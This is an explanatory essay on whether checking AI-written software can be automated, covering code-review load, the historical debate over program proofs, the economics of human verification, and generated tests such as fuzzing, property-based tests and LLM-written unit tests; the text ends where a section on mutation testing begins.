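# Can the verification of AI-written software be automated? Test generation, formal proof and simulation

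## What it means to verify software, and what people do in it today

Software verification means checking that a program does what its specification requires. A specification is an informal or mathematical statement of what the program must do. Programmers verify software partly by reading one another's code and partly by using tools that run or analyze the program.

People now write a shrinking share of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of those companies' new code. Much of it comes from coding agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools so that they can write, run and change code by themselves. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot read code as fast as its model produces it. Daniel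 Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Whether machines can also check the code depends on what checking involves.

### From a wish to its effect

Suppose a clinic loses too many hours to missed appointments, and its manager wants fewer of them. The manager writes a requirement that every patient be texted the day before. An analyst turns the requirement into a specification precise enough to build from: for each confirmed appointment with a mobile number on file, send exactly one message 24 hours before the start, and none if the patient has cancelled. A programmer or a coding agent writes the code. The code then runs on a real machine, whose clock may be wrong, and sends the messages through a telephone company's service. Patients read the text and either come or stay away.

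Something can be lost at every link, and each link has its own check. People check the requirement against the wish by talking. The manager asks the receptionists why patients miss appointments, and may learn that half of those patients had not forgotten but could not get through to cancel. To check the specification against the requirement, someone reads it back to the people who asked for it and asks them about awkward cases, such as what should happen when a patient books in the morning for the same afternoon and the time for the reminder has already passed.

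Developers use tests, proofs and code review to check the code against its specification. To check how the code behaves when it runs, they try it with the message service, or a copy of it, and then monitor it. The service may deliver a text but fail to confirm it, in which case the program sends a second one. Finally, the clinic counts missed appointments before and after the program is introduced and listens to complaints. It might learn only then that a text to a shared family phone disclosed a visit that a patient had wanted to keep private.

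If the appointment is on a Monday morning, the message goes out on Sunday, when nobody answers the clinic's telephone. A patient who needs to cancel can't, and the slot stays empty. The program meets its specification and passes every test drawn from it. The fault is one of validation, which means checking that the specification asks for what users need. In *Beyond Code*, a report on a workshop of computing researchers, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) express the difference between verification and validation as two questions: "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" They expect engineers to spend more of their effort on the second as code gets cheaper. They also say that much of what users intend is lost early in development, because constraints left unstated in ordinary language disappear without a trace on the way to code.

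Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "verification" to mean a user's ability to judge whether an agent's output meets both stated and implicit requirements, which includes a good deal of validation. A claim that a tool automates verification can therefore mean different things, so it helps to ask which links of the chain the tool addresses.

People mainly use four methods in the middle of the chain. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, a tester could book an appointment for Thursday at three, set the clock to Wednesday at three, and check that the program sends exactly one message. The test settles only that case, and it requires a way to determine the correct result, called a test oracle, which is a problem in its own right.

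A proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets a formal specification on every input the specification covers. For example, it could show that no appointment, whatever its date, ever triggers two messages. A computer can check each step, but the conclusion still depends on the proof's assumptions about the clock and the message service.

Simulation replaces part of the world with software, such as a mock message service that loses every tenth text, or a year of invented bookings processed in a minute. The results apply to the real clinic to the extent that the simulated parts behave like the real ones.

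In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team merges it into the shared code. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and in most companies, the author submits the change as a pull request, which reviewers comment on and approve or reject.

### Four jobs

This chain involves four separate jobs, though in a small team one person may do them all. Somebody says what is wanted. Somebody produces evidence by writing tests, building a proof or reading the change line by line. Somebody decides whether that evidence is enough for this change, given the consequences of a mistake. And somebody answers for the release. That person takes the call from the clinic's director when four hundred patients get a text at three in the morning, and in some industries is also legally responsible.

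*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 23 studies, similarly treats stating intent, verifying systematically, exercising accountable judgement and managing several agents at once as distinct skills. It reports a consistent view in the literature that accountability stays with people.

Practitioners seem to distinguish the jobs more sharply when an AI has written the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve, against 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3%, against 14.6%. These answers are self-reported,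 but they fit a point that Wang and colleagues make: when one AI produces both the code and its tests, the tests no longer count as independent support, and the user has to check whether they capture what was wanted. The AI has then taken over the second job but added work to the third, so whether verification can be automated is a separate question for each job.

### Review under load

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, along with logs of who used AI coding tools and when. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from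 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI did not cause all of that rise. Because developers adopted the tools at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46, combining a jump of about 12% at adoption with a gain that grows as the developer uses the tools more. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random and two alternative estimators gave smaller figures that were not significant at the 5% level.

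Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

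The effect of this on software quality is less clear. Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier one, did not become a larger share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the problems that people had stopped catching, or perhaps human comments had never prevented many reverts. He and colleagues claim only that they see no sudden drop in quality, since reverts don't reflect undiscovered defects, outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so its gains in output are probably near the top of what others can expect.

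Review is also thin in open-source projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. Neither people nor AI reviewed 61% of them, and only AI reviewed 59% of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests produced by people and AI together drew no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

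Within the same repositories, people seem to review AI-written code about as often as human-written code. Duma and colleagues found that 29% of AI-written pull requests went unreviewed, against 35% of human-written ones, and their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But around a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent to fix or rerun something, against less than 2% on human-written changes.

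Bodkin and colleagues tracked human comments on pull requests in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% on those without it. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean less careful reading, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

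### How well people review

Human review has never been very good at finding faults. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two studies at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers mostly offered style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews do not catch deep errors of logic. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Beller and colleagues, in which only about 15% of the changes prompted by review concerned what the program does. Most of the rest concerned structure and documentation. Review also has other uses, above all spreading knowledge of the code through a team.

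Code may be harder to review when AI wrote it. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Reviewers who receive an AI-written change that already passes the automated tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Faulty AI-written code also tends to look right, because language models generate likely text. Spinellis argues this from general psychology, without measurements of reviewers.

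Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed revisions of code. Telling the developers that an AI or a person had written the revision made no statistically supported difference, but greater complexity led them to accept more of the wrong revisions.

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Participants spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, a proxy for thoroughness, stayed the same. The files contained planted faults, but the experiment did not measure whether participants found them.

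Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they require more evidence for such changes, and 43.9% said they would block approval while doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for human-written changes. The company records offer modest support for this. After controlling for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They found no extra rounds of review, but Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

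When reviewing a single change, then, people appear to examine AI-written code at least as closely as any other code. The strain comes from the number of changes. These studies don't report what share of faults people catch in everyday review of AI-written changes, so they provide no baseline for comparing a tool with human reviewers.

### Two positions

One position is that machines can take over verification, because generated tests, machine-checked proofs, simulated environments and AI reviewers can both supply the evidence and evaluate it. Monperrus defends a version of this for code review, but would require human approval only for high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

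The opposing position is that verification requires checking the program against the world in which it runs, and a person to judge what is wanted there. On this view, a tool that compares the reminder program with its specification won't catch the mistake of texting the clinic's Monday patients on a Sunday if the specification itself calls for it.

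## The argument that checking software requires contact with the world

The view that verifying software requires contact with the world and a person's judgment predates AI coding tools. Its main texts date from the 1970s and 1980s, when some computer scientists hoped that mathematical proof would make programs dependable and others thought it would not. The critics gave quite different reasons, and some have held up better than others.

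### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. It describes a written proof as only a message. The proof's author explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If it survives, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Through this process, mathematicians find errors and become more confident in the theorem. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find each other's mistake. A third group's proof then shifted opinion towards the American result.

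A formal proof that a program meets its specification gets no such treatment, because it is too long and dull for anyone to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer can only take it on faith. (They also doubted that anyone could build such a verifier, and predicted that for a real program the message would never appear.)

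This part of the argument is less convincing now. A proof checker doesn't tire, and if it is sound, it can go through 20,000 small steps more dependably than a referee. Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), has since credited it with excellent observations but complained that it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with only its most naive advocates.

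The paper also raises objections that don't depend on readers. People state requirements informally and programs are formal, so going from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. A proof that code matches its specification is useful only if the two were developed independently, and in practice developers keep adjusting each in light of the other. Real specifications are also large and unstable. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and De Millo and colleagues thought that specifications for such systems change daily or even hourly. They also warned that people who believe a system cannot fail stop preparing for failure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had left out special provisions for run-time errors because they expected none.

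### Programs, models and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not thought of.

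*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program will deal with, and write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and the proof still succeeds.

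Smith drew this as a row of three boxes, with the program on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logic deals with the link between program and model, but he wrote that there was no theory of the link between model and world. He wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree. In his example, a specification asks for two numbers A and B that multiply to C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, so for 14 it gives the useless answer 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 still allows −1 and −14.

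Simulation has the same problem, since people build simulations from models too. Smith thought people came to trust a program because it had behaved acceptably for a long time in the place where they meant to use it. He therefore worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield the United States was then planning, which would need an estimated ten million lines of code and could not be given a real trial.

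Smith's argument did not depend on proof being impractical, since by then researchers had reported correctness proofs for small compilers and operating systems. He thought the limits of models applied to people too, writing that "Both people and computers are restrained by the same truths." In his view, everyone should be as uneasy about a person having a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike as about a computer having the same few seconds. He also accepted that machines can learn from the world. An industrial robot, for example, forms an internal model of a part on a conveyor belt, reaches for the part, and uses a camera or force sensor to check whether the model was right.

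### Whether a proof can cover a physical machine

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and so open to deductive proof, from programs, which have effects in a physical machine. A proof can establish what follows from a description of the clinic's reminder program, but what a particular server does when it loads that program also depends on its chips and on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. People know about chips and compilers only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

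*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter of protest to the journal from ten researchers, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had attacked a goal nobody in the field held. Fetzer replied in print, separating absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which does apply to them but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless and said he objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it guarantees performance. After this reply, the two sides disagreed fairly little about what a proof provides.

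Fetzer was disputing a claim that had actually been made. In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote that everything a program will do when it runs can in principle be worked out from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". The logician Jon Barwise quoted this in a survey of the dispute, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that these words could refer either to the physical surroundings or to a mathematical model of them. Fetzer was right if Hoare meant the physical surroundings, but if Hoare meant a model, such proofs are possible and are as useful as the model is accurate.

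Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, argued that the same gap exists between any piece of applied mathematics and its subject. Engineers still use equations even though no theorem guarantees that a bridge will stand. If anything, computers are an easier case, because people built them and know how they work. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for mistaking a model for the thing it models, and he found this mistake on both sides of the debate.

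But Barwise also distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which has to do its job among users. Proving the second would require a model of what users believe about the program, what they want from it, and even how well they handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. So although he had an answer to Fetzer about the machine, he largely agreed with Smith about its surroundings.

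In a shorter reply, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2019) pointed out in *Fetzer* that proving a trivially true specification takes one line for any program, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, though a trivially true specification has no practical use.

Hoare's own view changed. In a 1986 article, which Dudley's letter quotes, he described programs as mathematical expressions and programming as a mathematical activity, but admitted that "all the actual evidence is against" these principles. Ten years later, in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he attributed that reliability mostly to ordinary engineering: design reviews, well-aimed tests, the steady removal of faults from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. He still credited the theory with shaping how good programmers think. The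 practices he listed are close to what De Millo and colleagues had recommended in 1979, and much of that work depends on contact with the world.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Her claim about accidents is an expert's generalisation, not a count, but Smith's moonrise example also involves a fault in the requirements.

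### Human checking as the scarce resource

The older critics asked whether a check could ever be conclusive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask who will have time to make it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.)

In their model every task has two costs. The cost to automate, *c*<sub>A</sub>, is the cost of having an AI agent do it, and it falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is the cost for a person to confirm that the agent did the right thing. It can't fall nearly as fast, because people have limited time and attention, need experience to judge well, and must often wait for results. The economy has a fixed amount of human time to spend. As the first cost drops and the second stays high, agents take on more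 and more work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap. They call the portion that people can afford to verify the verifiable share. Tasks then fall into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
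| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A ten-line function whose output a programmer can check at a glance belongs at the top left, while a coding agent's overnight rewrite of a payment system probably belongs at the top right. Companies still have a reason to release work like the payment system rewrite, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

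Catalini and colleagues also expect the number of people who can check code to shrink, because AI is taking over the routine work through which people learn to judge it. They add that senior staff are recording their know-how in data that trains their replacements. Murray's summary of the paper for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by around 16%. That is consistent with AI taking over routine work, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of people able to verify code.

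How much we can conclude from the model depends on what counts as verification. If only human checking counts, human time limits it by definition. Catalini and colleagues reject letting AI check AI as a "tempting shortcut" that gives false confidence because both systems miss the same mistakes. Engineers call this a common-mode error. The objection is serious when one language model reviews another's code. It is weaker against a proof checker, or against a script that checks with the telephone company whether a text arrived, because neither was trained on the coding agent's training data.

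Verifying software also involves two kinds of delay, and automation can shorten only one of them. Reading code takes a person's time, which better tools might reduce. But a clinic that wants to know whether its reminders reduce missed appointments has to wait some weeks, even if the counting is automated.

Catalini and colleagues think the bad outcome can be avoided, and they call for investment in monitoring, training people and liability rules so that verification can grow along with AI output. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers fell behind, much as the model would predict, but quality did not visibly drop. Catalini and colleagues could answer that the damage builds up unseen, but this is hard to test with the records companies normally keep.

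### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the case against automating verification goes roughly like this:

1. A running program is a physical process that affects machines and people.
2. A proof or a simulation compares the program with a description of those machines and people.
3. Every description leaves something out, and studying the description alone won't reveal whether the omission matters.
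4. So anyone who wants to know whether the program will do what people need must have evidence from the world.
5. Machines cannot gather that evidence.
6. Only a person can judge whether the evidence is good enough.
7. So machines cannot take over verification.

Nobody in the debate denies step 1. Step 2 is true of proofs and simulations but not of every automated check, since an automated test can send a text message to a real phone.

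Step 3 comes from Smith, and Barwise replied that it matters more in some cases than in others. Smith agreed to an extent. He thought models had the best chance in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains, such as warehouse inventories, where people have already sorted the world into clear categories. A program that has to tell an attack from a moonrise depends on the world far more than one that sorts a list, which needs little beyond a working computer.

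Step 4 follows, but it mixes verification with validation. A proof and a working computer are nearly enough to establish whether the clinic's program ever requests two messages for one appointment. Whether the text reaches the patient also depends on the telephone company, so somebody has to check that it arrives. Whether a Sunday text is useful to patients with Monday appointments is a question of validation. Most of the memorable examples in this literature, including the moonrise, are failures of validation. They are good reasons to want evidence from the world, but they don't show that checking code against a given specification needs much of it.

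### Three separate claims

Steps 4, 5 and 6 are separate claims: verification needs evidence from the world, machines can't gather that evidence, and a person must judge it. People who argue for the first often write as though they had established all three.

The first does not imply the second. Smith's robot arm already gathers evidence from the world, and so would a reminder program that logs delivery receipts and counts missed appointments. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which AI agents use a product as its customers would, report what breaks, fix it and test again. For software that trades on a blockchain, the agents carry out transactions on a copy of the chain and check how the balances change. For a service that publishes trading signals, they compare its claims with live data. The paper reports more than 285 rounds on two products and 1,094 merged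 pull requests, and says the system's own test for regressions found none. It also reports a case where 38 unit tests passed although the feature they covered did not work at all.

These are one developer's figures for his own system, and a copied blockchain is partly a simulation. The figures can't show how many faults the agents missed. But the agents fetch live data from outside the program without help, which is enough to show that step 5 is false as a general rule.

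Step 5 needs the further premise that some of the evidence that matters is out of reach of any sensor, record or automated question. That may be true in particular cases. For example, a patient whose family read her reminder might tell a receptionist but never mention it in a feedback form. How often this happens would have to be checked for each product. The lack of a safe trial is a separate obstacle and doesn't support step 5, because it limits people as much as machines. Neither can test a missile shield in a real war.

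The third claim doesn't follow from the first two either. A person might collect all the evidence but leave the verdict to a rule, as when a company automatically withdraws a release once errors pass a set level. So step 6 needs its own premise, and the literature contains several.

One claim is that only users know what they want, and that they change their minds as they use the product. De Millo and colleagues' account of shifting specifications gives this some support. If the claim is true, nobody can write down the standard for judging the software once and for all, and somebody has to keep asking users what they want. Users are then needed as a source of evidence, but they are needed as judges only if no machine can predict their verdict, or ask for it and apply it, well enough for the purpose.

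Another is that good judgement draws on facts nobody thought to list in advance. The people who discounted the Thule alarm knew that Khrushchev was in New York, and no designer had told them to consider it. In 1985 this was a strong reason to keep people in charge, and Smith remarked that the programs of the day had no common sense. The reason is weaker now because a language model can bring up such facts without anyone having listed them, though experiments would have to show whether it does so reliably enough to handle a release without supervision. Smith declined to argue that a responsible machine was impossible in principle, and said only that the AI of his time was nowhere near it.

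Catalini and colleagues' claim that AI checkers share blind spots could also support step 6, but only if every automated judge available for the task had those blind spots and the human reviewers did not. Reviewers who approve a change because it looks right may be making the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

The last candidate is that somebody must answer for the result. A law or contract can require a named person to approve each release, and step 6 then holds for that release regardless of what machines can do. This gives the clinic's director someone to hold responsible, but the person who signs may not catch faults that an automated check would miss.

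## Tests generated by machine, and how they know the right answer

Computers can cheaply generate billions of test inputs. The test oracle, which checks whether each output is right, is harder to automate because someone must first decide what the right output is.

### The oracle problem

In a 1982 paper, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker questioned the assumption that a tester can always tell whether an output is correct. Often this is impossible or takes unreasonable effort. For example, engineers write a program to calculate the stresses in a bridge because they don't already know them. A 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues describes the main ways around this "oracle problem". Testers can take the answer from a specification, or derive it from something else they trust, such as documentation or an older version of the program. They can also look only for behavior that would be wrong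 in almost any program. When none of these methods works, a person has to judge the output.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit oracle" for the knowledge that crashes and similar errors are wrong whatever the specification says. It contrasts this with the general oracle, the behaviour people expect, which is "often ill-defined and only partly knowable".

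Some faults in the clinic's reminder program are easy to detect. If it crashes, anyone can see the fault without knowing anything about clinics. If the clinic replaces it with a faster version, a developer can run both on last month's appointments and compare the messages, because the old program already reflects decisions about who gets a text and when. But suppose the manager wants the program to offer a cancelled appointment to someone on the waiting list. It could text the person who has waited longest, the most urgent case, or ten people at once. It could do any of these without crashing, and there is no older program to compare it with, so no test can tell whether it is behaving correctly until somebody decides whom it should text.

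### Fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as small text files for a program that reads text. It alters one at random, perhaps by flipping bits or deleting a piece, and runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the program record which parts of the code ran. If the altered input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes; otherwise it discards it. After millions of rounds, the saved inputs reach code that purely random input would almost never reach.

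A fuzzer relies on the implicit oracle, reporting inputs that make the program crash or hang. Developers often add a detector that stops the program when it uses memory it has already released. None of this requires a specification, so people can fuzz almost any program, including one that has already been formally verified.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an idea of how much fuzzing finds. Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, and his team continuously fuzzes its parsers, the parts that read JavaScript, CSS and other formats. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 pull requests, or one per seven billion runs. An AI model writes each fix and people review it. Fuzzing can still be worthwhile at this rate, because each run takes little computing time and a crash in a parser can be a security hole. But a parser that read 1.5 as 15 without crashing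 could pass all 100 billion runs.

### Property-based testing

To catch that kind of mistake, a test has to include some information about what the program is for. A property-based test expresses that information as a general rule, so nobody has to work out the answer for each input.

A developer testing a function that splits a bill among a group of people in whole cents can write down the property that the shares must sum to the bill. A Python tool such as Hypothesis then generates many bills and group sizes, runs the function on each and looks for a case that violates the property. If the function splits 100 cents among three people as 33, 33 and 33, the shares sum to 99 and the test fails.

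However, a function that splits 100 cents into 100, 0 and 0 also passes. There are 5,151 ways to split 100 cents into three shares of zero or more, and all of them satisfy the property. A split of 200, −50 and −50 does too, if the function can return negative numbers. The developer can add a second property, that no two shares differ by more than one cent. That leaves only 34, 33 and 33, in any order, and it is up to the people sharing the bill to decide who pays the extra cent.

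A generator produces the inputs, but somebody has to think of the properties used to judge the outputs. If nobody can state a useful rule about a single output, a rule about how several outputs relate may still work. Testers call this a metamorphic test. For example, a tester who doesn't know which patients are in a database can still check that asking for all of them returns the same patients as the combined results of asking separately for those over 40, those not over 40 and those with no recorded age.

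### Agents that write properties

Coding agents can now propose the properties as well. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes one for Python, built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Given a file, module or function, the agent works out what should always be true of the code, then writes and runs Hypothesis tests to check it. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the code or the test. It revises bad tests, and for apparent faults in the code it writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem.

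The maintainers of the software can then judge whether the agent was right. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied this agent and a second tool to ten programs, including databases, compilers and deep learning libraries, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. The other 71 may include both false alarms and real faults that nobody has looked at yet.

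Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent with fuzzers built for particular kinds of program. The fuzzers reached more of the code in the compilers and in the database PostgreSQL, while the agent reached more of PyTorch, a deep learning library. They suggest combining the two, using a mature fuzzer to generate the inputs and a language model to write the properties. That seems sensible, since generating valid programs for a compiler is a specialised job and fuzzers usually detect little besides crashes.

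Confirmed bug reports don't show how many faults an agent missed. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures this with 100 problems in 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed faults to plant, and the benchmark's developers reviewed them and kept those that escaped each library's own tests. The agent had to expose them by testing properties taken from the documentation. The best agent found 83% of the faults, and 99.5% were reliably found by at least one of the sixteen combinations of model and prompt. This is modest evidence against the idea that AI checkers all share the same blind spots. But every planted fault contradicts something in the documentation, so people had solved the oracle problem before the agent started.

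### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference in their output. The inputs can come from a fuzzer, a generator or real use. The second program is the oracle, and it may be an established product that does the same job or a slow, simple one written for the test. To check the bill-splitting function, a developer could write a loop that assigns one cent to each diner in turn until the whole bill is divided. The loop would be too slow for large sums, but it is easy to see that it's right, and a computer can compare it with the fast version on a million random bills.

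When two programs disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Sometimes neither is, because the specification allows both results. The comparison also misses errors that both programs share, which are more likely when the same person or model wrote both.

*Ephyra* (2026) combines several of these methods. In its preliminary results, coding agents in interactive sessions wrote generators and properties for six open-source systems, ran the tests and sorted the failures. They used metamorphic rules, simplified models of the system and reference programs as oracles. The sessions led to 167 confirmed bugs, 151 of them in the database engines Turso (72), SQLite (63) and PostgreSQL (16). Researchers had already published good oracles for testing databases, so the agents could apply known methods to these programs. The results don't show how well the agents would do on software whose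 correct behaviour nobody has described.

### Unit tests written by language models

The most common kind of generated test is probably also the simplest. A developer gives a language model a function and asks for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program on fixed examples. The model chooses both the input and the expected output. For example, a test might check that splitting 100 cents among three people gives 34, 33 and 33.

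The value of a machine-generated test depends on where the model got the expected output. If it came from the developer's request or from documentation, the test compares the code with something outside it. If the model worked it out by reading the code, the test only confirms the code's current behaviour. Such a test may still catch an accidental change later, but it can't reveal a fault that is already there.

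Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven language models write tests for 470 small programming tasks to measure how much faulty code misleads the models. The models received a description of the task, correct or faulty code, or both. A test counted as accurate if the correct code passed it. When the models had the description and correct code, 73.9% of the tests were accurate, compared with 47.1% when the code was faulty. Tests written from the description alone were almost as accurate as those written from the description and correct code.

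Huang and colleagues then used 41 tasks from real Python projects. Models that saw the correct code wrote tests that detected 13.5% of the bugs, against 7.1% for models that saw the faulty code. These percentages are a poor guide to today's tools, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and Huang and colleagues had started with almost a thousand real tasks but excluded most of them because the models produced no correct tests for them. They conclude that generated tests are better suited to protecting mature code than to checking new code, where they may "bake in" errors. This matters for coding agents, since an agent that has just written a function is usually testing new code. More encouragingly, a model's own faulty code seemed to mislead it less than other faulty code did.

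Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, using models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 318 faulty methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects, each of which also has a repaired version. One method, which compares two pieces of text, wrongly reported "abc" and "abc" as different when the program stored them in different ways. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring them to be different.

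Zhao and colleagues called a test misguided if the faulty version of the code passed it and the repaired version failed it. When the models were given the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided and 2.98% exposed the fault. When they were given the repaired code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% would have exposed the fault. The repaired version also passed most of the other tests that the faulty version passed. Zhao and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues for counting every test that faulty code passes as evidence that the code misled the model. That criticism applies to one of the earlier measures but does not affect the comparisons of accuracy and bug detection.

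Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy. The model first described what a method was supposed to do, and then wrote tests from the description without seeing the code. On average, these tests exposed the fault in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45 when the model wrote tests directly from the code. When the model saw only the method's name and surroundings, with neither the code nor the description, the average was 55. Giving the model the description along with the code helped much less than replacing the code with the description.

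Even the best of these results leaves more than three quarters of the faulty methods undetected. Stronger models alone may not solve this, because the models that wrote the best tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misguided ones from faulty code (the two rates had a correlation of 0.72). Newer models may behave differently, but code that needs checking is still a poor source for the right answer.

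### Testing the tests

Machine-written tests are often judged by their coverage, the share of the code they run. But a test can run every line and check nothing. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant.

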